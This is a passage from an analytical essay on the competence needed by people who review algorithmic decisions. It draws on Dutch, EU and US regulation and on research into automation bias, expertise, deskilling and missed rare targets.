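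Reviewers also cannot detect some errors from a single file, however much they know. If a lender's system refuses women slightly more often than equally creditworthy men, each refusal may look reasonable, and the fault appears only when somebody compares decisions on many applicants.

### The Dutch authority's answer

In its March 2025 draft, under the heading "Competence", Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens requires reviewers, whom it calls assessors, to have the knowledge and skills to make the decision and at least a general understanding of how the algorithm arrives at its results. The organisation has to provide the information and training for this. The authority reasons that reviewers who don't understand the algorithm would have to go through the whole decision again before they could judge the algorithm's output.

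Redoing the whole decision is a good way to review it, and arguably the most independent one. But it takes as long as deciding by hand, and an organisation that bought the system to save time is unlikely to allow that for every file. In practice, a reviewer who knows the system knows where to look, and so has some chance of finding the error in a short review.

The draft also says that evaluating an algorithm can be more complex than making the decision without it. A caseworker deciding a claim by hand needs to know the facts and the rules, while one judging a system's recommendation must also work out which facts the system used and what its output means. The draft's questions for organisations include whether assessors know which factors the algorithm takes into account, whether they could make the decision without it, and whether they have a basic knowledge of statistics.

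A simple example shows why the question about statistics matters in a benefits office. Suppose an algorithm flags 90 per cent of fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of honest ones, and one claim in a hundred is fraudulent. Out of 10,000 claims, it flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about 15 per cent of the claims it flags are fraudulent. An investigator who hears that the system "catches 90 per cent of fraud" may open each file expecting to find a fraudster, and years of investigating fraud won't correct that expectation.

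The authority published its final guidance in July 2025, after the consultation. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises it as requiring "adequate" AI literacy of assessors. Two weeks later the authority applied the guidance in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an explanatory note to the Dutch Tax Administration. Under the note, an employee must be competent to take the decision and needs information and training to do so. The employee must also understand, at least in outline, how the tool reaches its output and how their own assessment shapes the final decision. The note's word for "competent" is *bekwaam*, which ordinarily means able or skilled, rather than *bevoegd*, the usual Dutch word for having official power. So the Dutch authority, unlike the Spanish one, uses competence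 to mean ability.

Some organisations could not at present meet even a requirement for outline understanding, because reviewers can't learn how a system works if the organisation doesn't know. The Tax Administration told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens about more than 100 tools that it uses to select cases, such as tax returns, for extra attention. The oldest dates from around 1994. For more than a quarter of the tools, the Administration did not know or did not state how many selection rules they contained. For almost 15 per cent, nobody had recorded how the selection criteria came about. The difficulty was mostly poor records rather than mathematical complexity, since only a few of the tools relied on machine learning to set or weight their criteria.

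### When nobody has both

Some decisions need such specialised knowledge that one person can't master both the subject and the technical details of the algorithm. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft gives the example of medicine. For these cases it suggests a "team-in-the-loop", in which the assessors who decide about individuals work with colleagues who know how to evaluate the algorithm.

In such a team, the person who decides has both the authority and the domain knowledge, and a colleague supplies only the technical knowledge. Pairing the manager who had the power to override with the caseworker who knew benefits law would split authority and domain knowledge between two people. The team is therefore easier to reconcile with laws that require the same person to have authority and competence.

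The team can still fail if neither member knows when to consult the other. In the housing benefit case, the caseworker sees the award letter but may assume that the system has allowed for it. The data scientist, who knows that the system counts every euro in the account, never opens the file. Together they know enough to find the error, but neither sees a reason to ask the other. Even in a team, therefore, the decision-maker can leave the mathematics to a colleague but must know what the system takes into account and what it ignores.

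Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide the work further in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. An operator might watch individual outputs, a domain expert review borderline cases, developers analyse the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer monitor whether the operators and developers communicate. In their hospital example, an AI tool scans head CT images for bleeding. Radiologists or emergency doctors use its output to make the diagnosis, a senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's performance. They insist that the organisation assign these tasks explicitly. This arrangement is suited to catching errors that appear only across many cases, which a radiologist reading one scan could not be expected to find. The paper proposes a framework and does not test whether hospitals that divide the work this way catch more errors.

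PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that several organisations and experts who answered the Dutch consultation warned against holding reviewers accountable for errors that come from wider organisational choices. They also observed that a reviewer's involvement can make a system seem legitimate while making it less accountable. An organisation could abuse the knowledge requirement in this way by giving its reviewers a course on the algorithm and then blaming them for the algorithm's errors.

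### Laws that require expertise in the particular case

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, puts more weight on knowledge of the subject. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) uses the examples of a system that looks for disease in MRI scans and one that gives mortgage applicants a credit score. The EDPS writes that effective oversight of such systems might only be possible if the operator has the necessary expertise in the relevant field, such as radiology or finance. It does not offer this as an interpretation of the law.

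California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI or other software to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" in the request, may make that decision. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

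California's standard ties competence to the case more closely than any of the European laws do. A health professional needs both a licence and competence in the clinical issues that the patient's request raises. A reviewer could therefore be competent to decide a request for knee surgery but not one for a cancer drug. The standard is older than the concern about AI. California already applied it to people who refused treatment requests on behalf of health plans, and the 2024 bill extended it to decisions in which software plays a part.

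Other states have since passed laws on the same subject, most of them with less to say about the reviewer's expertise:

- Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial on grounds of medical necessity individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.
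- Texas's Senate Bill 815, in force since September 2025, bars the firms that review treatment requests from using an automated decision system to make an adverse determination, wholly or partly.
- Maryland's House Bill 820, from 2025, resembles the Californian law in requiring the software to use the patient's own clinical information and in forbidding it to deny care.
- Nebraska's Legislative Bill 77, also from 2025, prevents insurers from using an AI-based algorithm as the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary.

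California's SB 1120 requires the doctor to know the subject but not the software, and Arizona's bill doesn't require knowledge of the software either. California's privacy rules require the reviewer to understand only the system's output, not the subject. The Dutch authority's standard would require knowledge of both the subject and the system. The omission in SB 1120 is easier to defend than the one in the privacy rules, because a doctor who works through the patient's history can reach an independent conclusion without understanding the software, provided the insurer allows enough time. A reviewer who can interpret a credit score but knows nothing about lending has no basis for an independent conclusion.

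### What experts do with wrong advice

Experts resist wrong advice better than people with less expertise, though not as well as the laws seem to assume. *Do as AI Say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who had less expertise in reading chest X-rays. Each doctor reviewed X-rays from eight cases with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system.

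Radiologists and other doctors both diagnosed less accurately when the advice was wrong. About 28 per cent of the radiologists misdiagnosed both of the cases with bad advice, compared with about 42 per cent of the other doctors, so domain knowledge helped but did not prevent all such errors.

The radiologists rated advice as poorer when it was labelled "AI", but wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried. General suspicion of AI therefore did not substitute for knowledge of the system. The experiment could not test whether such knowledge helps, because there was no real system whose weaknesses the doctors could have learnt. Whether more years in the same specialty would have helped is a separate question from whether a doctor has the specialty at all.

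A reviewer can know the subject well and still not know how to use the system's output. The EDPS describes what appears to be such a case in the Basque Country, where judges and police officers use a risk assessment called EPV-R to estimate the likelihood of severe violence by an intimate partner. The EDPS cites reports that many of them lacked the training to interpret its output and were unsure how to take the risk scores into account. Some followed the recommendations without critical evaluation.

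Professional knowledge seems to help even less against discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran experiments on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals. According to the EDPS's summary of the study, some professionals received recommendations from an AI system and others did not. The researchers used two systems, one designed to reduce bias and one not. The professionals showed no tendency to follow the fair recommendations over the unfair ones.

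There are two ways to explain this result, and they call for different remedies. The professionals may have been unable to tell the systems apart, since a recommendation to reject one applicant looks much the same whichever system it comes from. In that case they lacked system knowledge, such as the rates at which each system rejected men and women. Or they may have noticed the difference and not cared enough. The study also found that employees tended to put the company's interests before fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or only implied them. More training in statistics would not change that. Sterz and colleagues would call it a problem of fitting intentions, not epistemic access. The summary does not show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

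### Does it help to teach people about the system?

When reviewers don't know enough about the system, organisations most often give them a training course. According to EDPS, the course should teach them what the system can and can't do, how it works in general terms, what reviewers are supposed to achieve, and which kind of mistake does more harm. Wrongly flagging a payment as fraud annoys a bank's customer, but a patient may die if a hospital misses her breast cancer.

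The most useful item on its list is probably a sample of the system's failures. The EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. The reviewer of the housing benefit claim might well have caught the error after seeing one earlier case in which the system had counted a back-payment as savings. A lecture on how the algorithm works would not have helped with that.

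Some organisations hope to avoid training by showing an explanation next to each recommendation, but the results are mixed. EDPS cites work in which explanations reduced over-reliance, especially when the task was hard and the explanations simple, and other work in which they increased it. In a 2021 experiment, researchers gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients who needed antidepressants, some with a machine's recommendation and an explanation. When the recommendation was wrong and the explanation was limited but easy to understand, the clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often.

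An explanation can be accurate even when the recommendation is wrong. "Refused because the balance exceeds the savings limit" accurately describes what the benefits system did, but it doesn't mention back-payments because the system has no way to represent them. As the EDPS points out, explanation tools usually clarify routine decisions and may not expose a model's limits in unusual cases, where a reviewer most needs to see them.

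A small recent trial gives some reason to doubt general courses as well. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to half of the doctors. Those doctors averaged about 73 per cent, against about 85 per cent for the other half.

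Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. But doctors could still be misled after 20 hours of general teaching on AI, so employers can't safely treat a certificate in AI literacy as proof of competence. A better trial would randomly assign some reviewers to study the known failures of the system they use and others to take a general course. It would have to count both the correct and the wrong recommendations that reviewers overrode, because a course that only made people more suspicious would increase both.

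### What can a reviewer add to a system that is better than people?

Even a knowledgeable reviewer may be unable to improve on the system, contrary to the assumption made so far. Veale, Binns and Van Kleek (2018) raised this possibility in *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning*. They argued that if a system legitimately outperforms people, meaningful human input becomes very difficult, and any routine disagreement with the system would be "at best arbitrary and at worst, harmful". They concluded that the 2018 guidelines imply that systems expected to outperform people must always count as solely automated.

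In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noticed a similar problem in factories and cockpits. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it works. She called this "an impossible task" in the passage the EDPS quotes.

The experimental evidence largely supports the objection. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, a person working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two working alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination did better than either, by about 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI alone was better, adding a person worsened the result by about 0.54.

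Most of the AI systems in these experiments were much weaker than those in use today. The reviewer's position is probably worse now, because more tasks belong in the second group. In a trial that Goh and colleagues published in October 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, barely above the 74 per cent of those with only their usual resources, although GPT-4 by itself scored 92 per cent.

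A defender of human review can reply that the reviewer may have facts that the system lacks. The doctors in the trial by Goh and colleagues did not have this advantage, because they worked from the same written case as the model, but a caseworker might have an award letter that the system never processed. A reviewer can therefore be worse than the system on average and still be better on the cases that depend on such a fact.

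Suppose a benefits system gets 40 out of 1,000 claims wrong, and a caseworker deciding the same claims by hand would get 80 wrong. Fifteen of the system's errors involve back-payments, which the caseworker can recognise from the letters on file. If the caseworker overrides only those 15 recommendations, 25 errors remain, fewer than either would have made alone. If the caseworker also overturns 30 correct recommendations on hunches, the total rises to 55, more than the system would have made without a reviewer.

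Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians with statistical formulas in the 1950s, gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema this week. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) and found that clinicians who were free to make exceptions made so many that they would have been right more often if they had always followed the formula.

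The reply therefore works only if the reviewer can tell a fact that the system missed from one it has already taken into account. This requires knowledge of the system, but not very technical knowledge, and a list of the data the system uses would often be enough. It also requires knowledge of the subject, because most facts that a system misses make no difference to the decision. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft includes the questions of whether assessors have more information than the algorithm and, if not, whether they can get it. An organisation that answers no to both can hardly use this reply to Veale and colleagues.

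The draft also gives an example of dividing the work so that the person adds something by doing a different task from the algorithm. When a delivery company receives a complaint about a courier, the algorithm uses the customer's rating to select complaints for further investigation. The assessor judges whether the complaint is specific and serious or too vague to be anything but harassment. Veale and colleagues concluded that designers should build systems whose results people can add to.

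More information is not always better. The Dutch authority warns that reviewers bring their own biases, that data protection law limits what they may collect, and that asking for more information can burden the person affected. Reviewers may also lose some of their information advantage over the system with time. Once the benefits office records back-payments in a separate field, the system can exclude them, and the caseworker has one fewer reason to override it. The advantage lasts longest for information that nobody could have entered in advance, such as the applicant's own account of an unusual situation.

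A credit score may predict missed payments more accurately than any employee can. It is not necessarily better at deciding whether the lender should hold a disputed debt against an applicant, because that depends partly on what is fair and whether the record is correct. The objection of Veale and colleagues is strongest where everybody agrees on what a right answer is, and weaker where the decision involves discretion. Even then, reviewers need some criteria, or their disagreement with the system really will be arbitrary.

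The objection succeeds when the system has all the relevant facts, the right answer is clear, and the system reaches it more often than people do. Human review before the decision would then add delay and a few errors. The lender or benefits office should stop presenting the decision as partly human and should meet the legal conditions for a solely automated one, including review on request. Review on request is also when a person is most likely to have information the system lacks, because applicants who complain can bring the missing letter.

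## Do years of experience make a better reviewer?

Years of service are the easiest thing for an employer to go by when choosing a reviewer. They appear on every CV, take little effort to check and sound convincing to an outsider. Long service usually brings domain knowledge too, because a caseworker who has handled thousands of housing benefit claims has probably seen a back-payment before. But a reviewer also has to notice when a recommendation is wrong, and people can do a job for twenty years without getting better at that.

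### When experience teaches

Practice improves judgment only under two conditions, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The work must contain regularities that a person can learn, and the person needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. An anaesthetist gets such feedback because a wrong dose shows in the patient's blood pressure within minutes.

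A loan reviewer gets very little feedback on his decisions. If he wrongly confirms a refusal, the applicant goes elsewhere and the lender never finds out that she would have repaid. If he overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the lender records the loss. Over ten years he may hear about his bad overrides but almost never about his bad confirmations, so he could easily conclude that he should override less, even if most of his mistakes were refusals he should have overturned.

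Benefits reviewers can learn a little more, because claimants appeal, but they can still grow more confident for years without becoming more skilled. Suppose a caseworker confirms 1,000 refusals, 40 of them wrong, and a quarter of those 40 claimants appeal and win. If she hears about all ten, she may think she was right 99 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 96. She may also hear months later, when she no longer remembers why the file looked sound.

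A more accurate system gives a reviewer fewer errors to learn from. A reviewer who sees 4,000 files a year meets 160 wrong recommendations if the system errs in 4 per cent of cases, but only 20 if it errs in half a per cent. An employer can partly make up for this by sending reviewers the result of every appeal together with the original file. Without those results, a year of work gives reviewers little practice in catching errors.

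### Passport officers

Passport officers compare faces for a living but seldom learn of their mistakes, because people who obtain passports by fraud don't report it. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues asked officers to compare photos with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the photos that showed someone else. In a further test, students were as accurate as the officers, and on a standardised face-matching task the officers did no better than the general population. Some officers were very accurate, but neither length of experience nor training predicted which ones.

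White then studied a task closer to algorithmic review in the 2015 paper *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. Software searched a database of passport photos and listed the people who most resembled an applicant. Participants then decided whether any of them was the applicant. Students and the passport staff who used the system daily performed about equally well. Facial examiners, a small group of highly trained specialists, did about 20 percentage points better.

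The examiners' advantage did not grow with length of service. The correlation between accuracy and years at the Australian Passport Office was zero among seven examiners and about −0.25 among 24 review staff. The second correlation is not statistically significant but, if anything, suggests that longer-serving staff did slightly worse. Individual accuracy ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. Samples this small could hide a modest benefit of experience, but probably not a large one.

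The reason the examiners did better is less clear. They had specialist training, but the office had also selected them for the role, and they may already have been good at matching faces. The ordinary officers' training made no visible difference in the 2014 study, so a short course is unlikely to explain the examiners' advantage.

Face recognition software has improved greatly since 2015. The people it lists may now look more like the applicant, which would make the reviewer's choice harder, and better software does not help reviewers learn more from unaided practice. A deployer that used seniority to pick the two people who must confirm a biometric match under the AI Act could choose two of its least accurate staff.

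### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Radiologists are better placed to learn from their cases, because a biopsy or a later scan can show whether they were right. Experience does seem to help them more. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every image. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

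The 11 inexperienced radiologists had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to the trade magazine *Diagnostic Imaging*. The five very experienced ones averaged more than 15 years, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

| Group | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
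|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups did almost equally well, so an employer who looked only at those cases would have seen hardly any benefit from experience. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the beginners, but they rated more than half of those mammograms incorrectly. The moderately experienced radiologists did only five percentage points better than the beginners, although they were significantly less likely to follow a suggestion that put a mammogram in too high a category.

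*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the system behind these percentages was simulated, that its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The high error rate may have made the radiologists perform worse than they would at work, or it may have helped them, because seeing wrong suggestions in almost a third of cases gave them more chance to become suspicious. The size of the top group's advantage is also uncertain because the group had only five people.

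Later trials with real systems give a more favourable picture of AI-assisted screening overall. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women that Sánchez summarises, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard double reading. Cancers the AI misses are still a weakness. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it, despite their professional screening experience.

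### Who benefits from AI help?

An employer might instead ask which staff do better overall with the system. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) covers 140 radiologists who looked for 15 kinds of finding on chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions. The radiologists rated the probability of each finding from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far each answer was from the probability they treated as correct.

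The effect of AI help varied considerably between radiologists. Averaged over all findings, it ranged from increasing a radiologist's error by about 1.3 points to reducing it by about 1.4, when average errors without AI were between about 6 and 14 points. Yu and colleagues tried to predict who would gain. They divided the radiologists at the median of six years' experience and found no significant difference between the two halves. Neither specialising in chest imaging nor having used AI tools before predicted the gain. When they combined the three characteristics, the radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and those predicted to gain less improved by 0.09.

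Radiologists' skill without AI was also a poor predictor of how much they gained from using it. Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and the gain from AI on another. If they had used the same cases for both, a radiologist who happened to do badly on a case without AI would probably have done better on it with AI, and the improvement would have looked like a benefit of the system. When they tried this, they found a strong but false link between low skill and large gains. The AI's errors had more influence, since inaccurate predictions made the radiologists' answers worse.

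Some smaller studies suggest that beginners gain more from AI assistance. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, covers 13 studies with results for individual readers. In one of them, on lung nodules, the sensitivity of readers with less than five years' experience rose to about the level of those with ten years or more. But many of the studies had only one reader at a given level of experience. Even if the system helps beginners catch up, an employer still needs to know what they do when it is wrong.

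The results of Dratsch and Yu are compatible. Dratsch and colleagues looked separately at wrong suggestions, whereas Yu and colleagues averaged the effects of good and bad predictions. A veteran who resists bad advice may also ignore good advice, and the two habits would partly cancel out in an average. One study also compared people with five months and fifteen years of experience, a much larger gap than in the other, which divided radiologists at six years. Experience may teach a lot at the start and much less later, though neither study followed the same people over time.

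### Call workers who received wrong scores

These experiments all put people in a test setting, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) studied real decisions. Call workers at an American child-welfare hotline used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect needed an investigation. Because of a technical fault, some of the scores were miscalculated. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

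This study is some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch errors in ordinary work, but it does not show that they caught them because of their years in the job. When the score was based on a miscalculated child-welfare history, the workers could still see the correct history in the data system, as a new recruit could have. De-Arteaga and colleagues emphasise that the workers were free to contradict the score, which is a matter of authority rather than experience.

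The error was also easier to notice because the score could conflict with a record the worker could read. A system that weighs correct data badly produces no such conflict, so call workers might be less likely to catch its mistakes, however experienced they are.

### Does working with AI wear skills away?

Years in the job could even count against a reviewer if regular use of AI erodes the skill of working without it, an effect researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for marking possible growths on the screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the system was on some days and off on others, so the researchers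 could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a difference of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average, so experience evidently did not protect them from whatever caused the fall. The number of years since medical school also did not predict how often they found an adenoma.

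The cause is in doubt. The study was observational, and the software was not the only thing that changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests that the increased workload could explain the lower rate. He also doubts that a doctor with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may only have changed their habits.

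The results from days when the system was on add to the doubt. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which is also below the 28.4 per cent they had found without it a few months earlier. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been in more of a hurry. The fall on "off" days remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for differences they had not recorded. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

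Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal under the same title as the study, accept the finding but interpret it differently. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to others, and that this does harm only if the organisation fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend regular periods of work with the system switched off. Budzyń and two co-authors, in a published reply to this and other letters, describe their study as designed to generate hypotheses and call for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

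In a prospective trial published in June 2026, neither experienced nor less experienced doctors detected polyps at a significantly different rate after they stopped using AI than before they started. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9 per cent before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards.

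The trial does not refute the Polish study, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues, who share a co-author with the Polish study, suggest that deskilling may disappear after people stop using the system. The trial could also have missed a small lasting loss, since some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last period. A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found that detection without AI did not decline either. The journal's editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because the doctors may have improved for unrelated reasons over the three years, offsetting a loss.

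Lasting deskilling therefore looks less likely than it did in 2025, at least in colonoscopy. A short-term drop in skill among people who use AI most of the time is still plausible, and it matters more to human review, where the system stays in use. Once a benefits office has installed a system, a caseworker may never again decide a claim without it. The office could easily adapt the remedy that van de Sande and colleagues propose, for instance by hiding the recommendation on some claims until the caseworker has decided.

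### What a minimum-years rule would secure

If the benefits office required five years of casework from every reviewer, it would exclude complete beginners, who did worst when given wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment. Reviewers would probably also know the field fairly well, and a regulator could check compliance in minutes.

A rule requiring years of experience would not secure reviewers who usually catch the system's errors. Even radiologists with more than 15 years' experience on average misjudged most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion, and those with moderate experience did little better than beginners. The passport studies detected no benefit from experience, so they give no reason to expect the rule to help with tasks like face matching. The rule would also exclude talented newcomers and allow long-serving staff who had never been good at the task. Because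 years of service only increase, it could not be used to identify reviewers who had got worse.

The office could improve the rule by specifying what the years of experience must include. It might require a caseworker to have decided a certain number of claims without a recommendation and later seen the results of those claims on appeal. This would come closer to the conditions under which people learn from experience, although the office would first have to keep records of both. It would also have to keep giving new staff some claims to decide without a recommendation. Otherwise, five years after the system arrives, the caseworkers who joined with it will satisfy the original rule without ever having decided a claim on their own.

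## Is mental capacity part of competence?

A caseworker who knows benefits law and the system, and has years of practice, can still confirm a wrong refusal because she is distracted. Whether she lacked competence at that moment depends partly on what "mental capacity" means, and people use the phrase in three senses.

A person has legal capacity when the law treats their acts as binding, as when an adult signs a loan agreement. A law on reviewers could hardly mean this by "competence", because nearly every adult employee has it. Mental capacity can also mean lasting cognitive ability, or the reviewer's state of mind while reviewing a particular file.

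A reviewer's state at the time of a decision can matter in law without being part of competence. Deployers choose their overseers in advance, so "competence" in Article 26(2) of the AI Act could include lasting ability but could hardly include how a person feels on a particular day. The UK rule on solely automated decisions, by contrast, applies to each decision separately. If a reviewer confirms a loan refusal while half asleep, there is arguably no meaningful human involvement in that refusal, however able the reviewer is on other days.

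### The test in the Mental Capacity Act

English law already has a detailed test of whether a person can make a decision. It is in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs what others may do on behalf of adults in England and Wales who cannot decide for themselves. Under section 3, a person is unable to make a decision if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate the decision by any means. Failing at one of these is enough. Lawyers call this a functional test because it depends on what the person can do. Under section 2, the inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which may be temporary.

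A reviewer of the housing benefit claim needs the same four abilities. She must understand that the letter on file awards a back-payment, remember the amount when she opens the bank statement, weigh the letter against the recommendation, and record her override. The test is about ability, and a reviewer with automation bias could usually have weighed the letter. Her error still looks most like a failure to weigh information, since she may have read the contrary evidence and given it no effect.

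The test ties capacity to a particular matter "at the material time", which is its most useful feature for reviewers. *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide to the Act by the charity Mind, notes that someone who can make simpler decisions may still be unable to decide whether to move into a care home. Similarly, a caseworker may be able to review a tenant's simple claim but not one with three years of business accounts, or may be able to review both in the morning but neither by evening. The Act also protects people who can understand an explanation given in a suitable form, such as simple language or visual aids. An employer could apply that rule to a reviewer who struggles with a cluttered screen.

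The level of ability that the Act requires does not carry over to people who review algorithmic decisions. Whiting argues in *Evaluating Medico-Legal Decisional Competency Criteria* that legal tests of this kind determine who keeps authority over their own treatment, and should not require good decision-making. His example is a patient who refuses life-saving treatment out of an irrational fear. The patient may understand the risks, weigh them and still choose badly, and Whiting doubts that the law should take the choice away. The threshold is low because a patient who fails the test can lose control over their own body.

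People with mental capacity are free to make unwise decisions about their own lives, but a benefits reviewer has no such freedom when deciding about someone else's rent. A manager who has never handled a claim could easily pass the functional test of mental capacity and still confirm a wrong refusal.

### Why people miss rare things

People with good mental capacity still miss things when there is rarely anything to find. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed about four times as large a share of the tools when 1% of the pictures contained one as when 50% did.

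*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a trade-press report, describes a similar difference that Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found among professionals. Over nine months, they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases showed cancer. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) had 141 students look for a letter T among Ls. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* gives the results for players who looked for 78 kinds of illegal item.

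| Study | Share missed when targets were more common | Share missed when targets were rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 7% (target in 50% of pictures) | 30% (target in 1%) |
| Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe | 12% (cancer in 50% of cases) | 30% (ordinary screening work) |
| Peltier and Becker | 42% (target in 50% of displays) | 60% (target in 10%) |
| Mitroff and Biggs | 8% (items appearing more than 1% of the time) | 73% (items appearing less than 0.15% of the time) |

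People do not seem to get worse at telling targets from non-targets when targets are rare. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They distinguished between sensitivity (how well a searcher tells displays with a target from those without) and the criterion (how much evidence the searcher wants before answering "present"). Sensitivity hardly differed between common and rare targets, but the criterion was much stricter when targets were rare, by about 1.8 standard deviations. Professional searchers did not differ significantly from novices in this shift.

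The true shift may be smaller, because the most extreme results came from small studies, which can be a sign of publication bias. The shift was also larger when searchers learnt after every trial whether they had been right. Reviewers seldom learn that, so the problem may be smaller for them than laboratory studies suggest.

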